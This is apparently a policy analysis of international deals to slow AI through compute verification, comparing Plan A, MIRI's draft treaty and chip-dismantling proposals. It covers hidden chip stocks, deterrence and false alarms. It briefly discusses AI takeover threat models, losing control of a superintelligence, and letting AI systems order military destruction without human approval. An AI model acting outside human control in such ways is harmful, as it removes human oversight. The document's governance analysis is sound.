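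The two dangers could still combine. A commenter on the scenario suggests that a covert project might use its small stock to develop a better AI than anyone else has, then move that AI onto a few per cent of the legal chips. The hidden chips would only have to produce the software, because the declared data centres could then run it at speed. A covert project would not have this option in a world with few large data centres.

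AI Futures Project knew about this problem before it published the plan. Its main answer is to let each side quickly destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Davidson doubts governments would do this, and prefers to stop the growth of compute and let software improve slowly. AI Futures Project considers a version of this worth studying and says it might be easier to enforce. But Forethought acknowledges that letting software improve would help covert projects, because they could use the new software. It suggests better security, and designing the best software to run poorly on the kinds of chips a covert project would have.

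### When the same chips become more or less dangerous

A hidden stock of chips becomes less dangerous over time if the danger depends on its size relative to the legal stock. In Plan A, the legal stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. If the covert project began with 0.25% of the world's compute and lost 9% of its chips each year, its share after three years would be about 0.0015%. By then, legal AI systems could be far ahead of anything the project had built, and governments could use them for defence.

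Its share would not shrink in this way if a deal froze or dismantled the legal stock. A member of AI Futures Project considers a world that has destroyed its chip factories, but where a covert project still has 100,000 chips. The member thinks the project would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain a real one in this world. By 2040 it might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had made no progress. Chip failures would be a bigger problem in this world because the project could not easily find replacements. If 9% failed each year, 100,000 chips would fall to 39,000 in ten years, but a tenfold improvement in algorithms would more than make up for that.

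For some dangers, relative size matters less. If a certain amount of computing were enough to build an AI that could design a devastating weapon, the project would become more dangerous each year that its algorithms improved faster than its chips failed, however far ahead the legal systems were. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed to violate an agreement falls, the search for hidden sites will fail first, while the monitoring of declared chips and new production should last longer. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a task that needs 500,000 H100e today would need about 18,500 after three years and 6,200 after four. A site with 6,200 H100e is too small for satellites to detect reliably.

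## Whether a compute-based deal can tolerate unlocated chips

No search will find every chip, so a government that signs a compute-based deal has to decide how many missing chips it can accept. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. By this standard, a treaty can work even if some weapons stay hidden, provided they are too few to matter or would be found in time.

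### What counts as good enough

An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) gives three tests for a treaty. The United States and its allies must be better at detecting violations than the other side is at hiding them. Verification must suit the other side's record and the harm that cheating would do. There must be remedies quick enough to reverse that harm.

A treaty can pass these tests even if intelligence agencies miss a lot. The Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate its SS-23 missiles, but in 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some. The Cold War was ending, so the discovery made little military difference. But according to The Foreign Service Journal, it was unclear whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, because none of the three countries was a party to it. A chip deal could run into the same dispute over chips that a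 Chinese company had sent to a friendly country before the deal began.

Experts can estimate how many chips are missing, but politicians have to decide whether that number is acceptable. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, which means gathering data, from verification, which is a political judgement about whether a state is complying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake detectors could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Neither number came from a technical expert, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

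The preface to Krass's *Verification* (1985) says that arguments about verification are often really about whether to have arms control at all. Someone who insists on finding 99.9% of China's chips may have other reasons to oppose the deal.

### How many chips matter, and how soon

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon. Nobody has agreed on equivalent figures for chips. The numbers in the table differ enormously, mainly because they measure different things.

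| H100e | Source | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Scher and colleagues | Largest cluster allowed without monitoring |
| 10,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten | Smallest site that outsiders would usually find if nobody hid it |
| 150,000 | Calculated from Scher and Thiergart's target | Largest hidden stock that would slow a banned training run a hundredfold |
| 500,000 | AI Futures Project | Covert project in one branch of Plan A |

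MIRI's draft treaty allows unregistered clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total, according to Scher and colleagues. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, above which the treaty bans training, but only a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup>, above which training needs approval. One hidden cluster of that size would therefore not be very dangerous. The low limit is useful because it makes it harder to combine unregistered clusters into a large project.

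Scher and Thiergart think verification should make cheating many times harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. A run that took a leading company three months would then take a cheater 25 years. If the company had 15 million H100e, the cheater could have at most 150,000 for verification to meet this target. Plan A's covert project has more than three times that number, so Plan A would miss the target.

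Any fixed limit becomes too high as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

The standard also requires detection early enough for governments to confirm the discovery, agree on a response and carry it out before the hidden project succeeds. Under AI Futures Project's rule for converting compute into speed, a hidden project with 500,000 H100e might need 14 years to reach superintelligence, and one with 3 million might need 3.5 years, if the leading company had 15 million before the deal. The table shows the chance of detecting each project in time if the response takes a year.

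| Yearly chance of detection | 500,000 H100e (14 years) | 3 million H100e (3.5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 61% | 17% |
| 15% | 88% | 33% |
| 21% | 95% | 45% |

Even a poor search is more likely to stop the slow project than a good search is to stop the fast one. An accurate count at the start of the deal is therefore valuable even if it misses some chips, because a cheat with fewer chips needs more time, which gives the other side longer to find those chips.

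### When cheating pays

A government that is thinking of cheating has to compare what it could gain with what it could lose. Call the gain from an undetected project *G*, the loss from being caught in time *L*, and the chance of being caught *p*. On average, cheating pays if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating pointless, but if the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be 90%. At the 61% chance in the table, cheating would be worthwhile if the gain was more than about 1.6 times the loss. At 17%, it would be worthwhile even if the loss was over four times the gain.

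A hidden project can also fail without being caught. AI Futures Project gives the covert project in its scenario less than a 10% chance of success and concludes that a government would not think it worth trying, but that depends on how much the government stands to gain or lose. If the project had a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of being caught, cheating would still be worthwhile if the gain from success was more than five times the loss from being caught. A ruler might well put the gain that high, since the group also thinks superintelligence could let whoever controls it take over the world.

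One reader objected that China would benefit from slowing the United States even if China's covert project failed. This is a good reason for China to sign the deal but a weaker reason to cheat, because China would get the same benefit by complying and could lose it if the United States caught the cheating and ended the deal. The objection is stronger if China expects the deal to collapse soon anyway.

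The calculation assumes that leaders care only about average results. Where deterrence would otherwise require a 90% chance of being caught, a 75% chance would deter a leader who gave losses three times their normal weight. But a leader who expected the country to fall permanently behind might accept much worse odds, since obeying the deal would also look like losing.

It also assumes that the other side would carry out its threat. Suppose the gain and the loss are equal, but the victim would punish a cheat only half the time and otherwise let the project continue. Even if detection were certain, a cheat would then be no worse off on average than if it had complied.

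Plan A threatens a country that cheats with the loss of its data centres. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks either country would be deterred from carrying out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. The country retaliating would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By 2040 that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval, but a false alarm would then be even more dangerous.

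The threat may also be less believable from China than from the United States. Under Plan A, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040. If both sides destroyed their data centres, they would fall back on chips kept in storage, and China would have only a tenth as much compute as the United States. The destruction would therefore weaken China's relative position, whichever side was punishing the other. The cheat's hidden chips would also survive unless the other side knew where they were.

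The last assumption is that a cheating government does not fear the AI it is building. If a government thought that losing control of its AI would be ten times as bad as success would be good, a chance of about 9% of losing control would make even an undetectable project a bad bet. A commenter in the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario thinks that countries willing to sign such a deal would be too frightened of AI to cheat. Another replies that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and then secretly exceed it. The reply is persuasive for small violations, but a frightened government would want to avoid building superintelligence, even in secret.

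### What three kinds of deal do about hidden chips

Plan A is meant to make hidden chips unimportant by building a much larger monitored stock. It accepts that much of the new research will reach covert projects. One of the plan's authors has estimated, for three levels of openness, how much progress a covert project could use and how much safety information outsiders would receive.

| Research policy | AI progress available to covert projects | Important safety information available to outsiders |
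|---|---|---|
| Publish all algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release selected findings | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

These are rough personal estimates, but they show why the group accepts the leaks. Secrecy would keep most of the useful research from a covert project, but it would also leave the public and most governments unable to judge whether legal AI was safe. Whether to accept the leaks depends partly on how many chips are missing, since leaked algorithms are less useful to a project with few chips.

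A larger legal stock also makes misuse harder for inspectors to detect. Secretly misusing 500,000 H100e would take 0.25% of a monitored stock of 200 million, but only 0.002% of a stock of 25 billion, so inspectors would have to monitor the larger stock far more precisely to notice the same violation.

MIRI's draft treaty takes nearly the opposite approach. It would gather chips into monitored data centres, stop large training runs and restrict research. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so adding legal chips would not help. For the same reason, they reject plans that would monitor only new chips. They also think voluntary registration would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

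A halt would remove a covert project's supply of published research, but legal AI systems would no longer pull ahead of it. The halt might also have to last for decades. Even a project with a 7% chance of being detected each year would probably be found in that time, but its researchers would have longer to improve their algorithms. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and hopes to monitor them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

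A more drastic option is to destroy most AI chips and the factories that make them. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger proposes that governments compensate the companies and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Buying 500,000 H100s at twice the usual price would cost $30 billion to $40 billion, which is little compared with what AI companies spend. The offer could persuade smugglers and private owners to sell, but a government with a covert project would have no reason to.

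Dismantling would make it much harder to restart the race. A commenter on AI Futures Project's scenario thinks rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. Scher and colleagues estimate a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Dismantling would also make any chips the search missed a much larger share of what was left, as the table shows for a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e.

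| Deal | Legal stock (H100e) | Hidden chips as a share of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, after three years of fivefold growth | 25 billion | 0.002% |
| Halt that keeps existing chips | 200 million | 0.25% |
| Dismantling that leaves 1% of existing chips | 2 million | 20% |

If the danger is that a cheat might overtake everyone else, hidden chips matter least under Plan A and most after dismantling. Their share of the world's compute matters much less if the danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, because 500,000 chips can do the same amount of training in all three cases. A covert project would then be most dangerous under Plan A, where it could use published research. This is a large part of the disagreement between MIRI and AI Futures Project. Krueger thinks dismantling will become less effective the longer governments wait, because more chips will exist and each will be more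 powerful.

### Open breakdown and the fear of hidden chips

The deal might also collapse without anyone cheating in secret. Astral Codex Ten calls this the biggest risk of going too slowly and cites two nuclear agreements. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, and it expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran about two years after it took effect.

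One Plan A author sees about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. A co-author sees a 20% risk that a covert project would overtake the deal or come close enough to force the others to respond, and thinks this would be about 1.3 times as bad as a breakdown. Even with that weighting, breakdown is nearly twice as great a danger. Both percentages are personal guesses, and the two risks overlap because suspicion about hidden chips could itself cause a breakdown.

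A breakdown would do less damage after dismantling, because a new race would begin with very few chips. Under Plan A, it would begin with far more chips than exist today, unless both sides carried out their threats to destroy them. A government that worries mainly about breakdown might therefore prefer a deal that allows fewer legal chips, even though hidden chips would then matter more.

Fear can also lead a government to cheat first. Davidson warns that a country might start a secret project only because it expects its rival to do so. If cheating first would reliably prevent defeat, a government that sees a 10% chance that its rival is cheating has reason to cheat only if defeat would be more than ten times as bad as breaking the deal. If a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 2%, defeat would have to be more than 50 times as bad. Inspections can therefore prevent cheating by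 an honest but nervous country even if they never find anything. But if a government thinks defeat would end its independence, even a 2% chance might be too much. MIRI acknowledges that leaders could compare the risk of a hidden project with the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### False accusations

A deal that reacts strongly to missing chips will sometimes punish an honest country. Epoch AI's 90% range for the number of chips smuggled to China is 1.3 million H100e wide, more than twice the size of Plan A's covert project. In the earlier example of a Chinese declaration, a test with a 5% chance of falsely flagging an honest China had a 26% chance of detecting that it had withheld 500,000 H100e. If the chance that China had withheld them was 10% before the test, an alarm would raise it only to 37%, so most alarms would be false.

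False alarms would also add up. If both countries ran such a test every year and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 64%. In practice the results would not be independent, because an analyst who overestimated a country's stock one year would probably do so again the next. That might mean fewer false accusations, but each would be harder to clear up.

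A 37% probability is high enough to justify asking for serial numbers or visiting a suspicious building, but far too low to justify destroying a country's data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay about AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan describes almost no intermediate steps. In the scenario, the two countries' presidents settle one dispute by bargaining and threatening each other.

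A member of the group replies that they debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, and adds that openness and mutual threats would still be better than the present race. That may be true, but a government would want to know the procedure before making its economy vulnerable to a rival. The essay's author answers in the comments that radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, but identifying a dangerous AI project would depend on experts, who often disagree. MIRI's draft has more intermediate steps. Countries would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could go further if those failed.

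### The cost of looking more closely

Closer inspection would reduce false alarms, but it would also expose secrets. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one country can reveal the other's weaknesses. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the designs of data centres for hidden rooms, but an inspector who knew the layout well enough to rule them out would also know where to aim a missile. Searching for undeclared chips risks exposing more, because the most suspicious places may be military bases.

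Daley thinks AI will make the problem worse. Better analysis would find more violations in the same data, but it would also reveal more about everything else. If a country then shared less to protect itself, its rival would be less certain that it was complying, and the deal's opponents in the rival country could demand even more access.

The public worries instead about government surveillance. Astral Codex Ten replies that Plan A's chip rules resemble the American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. It estimates that the rules would make the chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95% of American industries, up from about 50% now, and might raise chip prices by a few per cent.

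This is a good answer for rules that only locate chips. The larger concern in the critical essay is that governments would have equipment inside the data centres that could read almost everything people did with AI. Plan A would allow guaranteed privacy on only 100,000 H100e worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee. The member of the AI Futures Project says the plan would still work with much more private use. If so, governments could drop much of this surveillance without losing track of the chips.

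### Whether either government would sign

A deal that leaves some chips hidden should be compared with having no deal. Without a deal, none of the rival's chips would be under agreed monitoring, so finding even 85% of them would be an improvement. But a deal would also restrain the United States, which would give up some or all of its lead. Hidden Chinese chips would then be more dangerous.

This makes the leading country harder to persuade. Daley points out that if a large lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to join even a limited monitoring agreement. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, argues that democracies must stay ahead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Davidson, who is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, worries that it would bring China close to equal in chips and algorithms, leaving China stronger if the deal failed.

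A confident Chinese government might refuse such an intrusive deal because it sees no need for one. The critical essay puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else. The member of AI Futures Project accepts that such confidence would weaken China's motive, but says that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign.

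Scher and colleagues say neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's own estimate is a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Public opinion may be more favourable. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But people who want slower progress may not want to share control of it with China.

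A weaker agreement might be easier to sign. Daley describes one in which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no limit on what it could build. A country could still use hidden chips for a secret run, but the other would have less to lose because it would not have slowed its own development. Such a deal could tolerate many more unlocated chips than a halt could, although it would do little to address the concerns of people who think the declared runs are themselves the danger.
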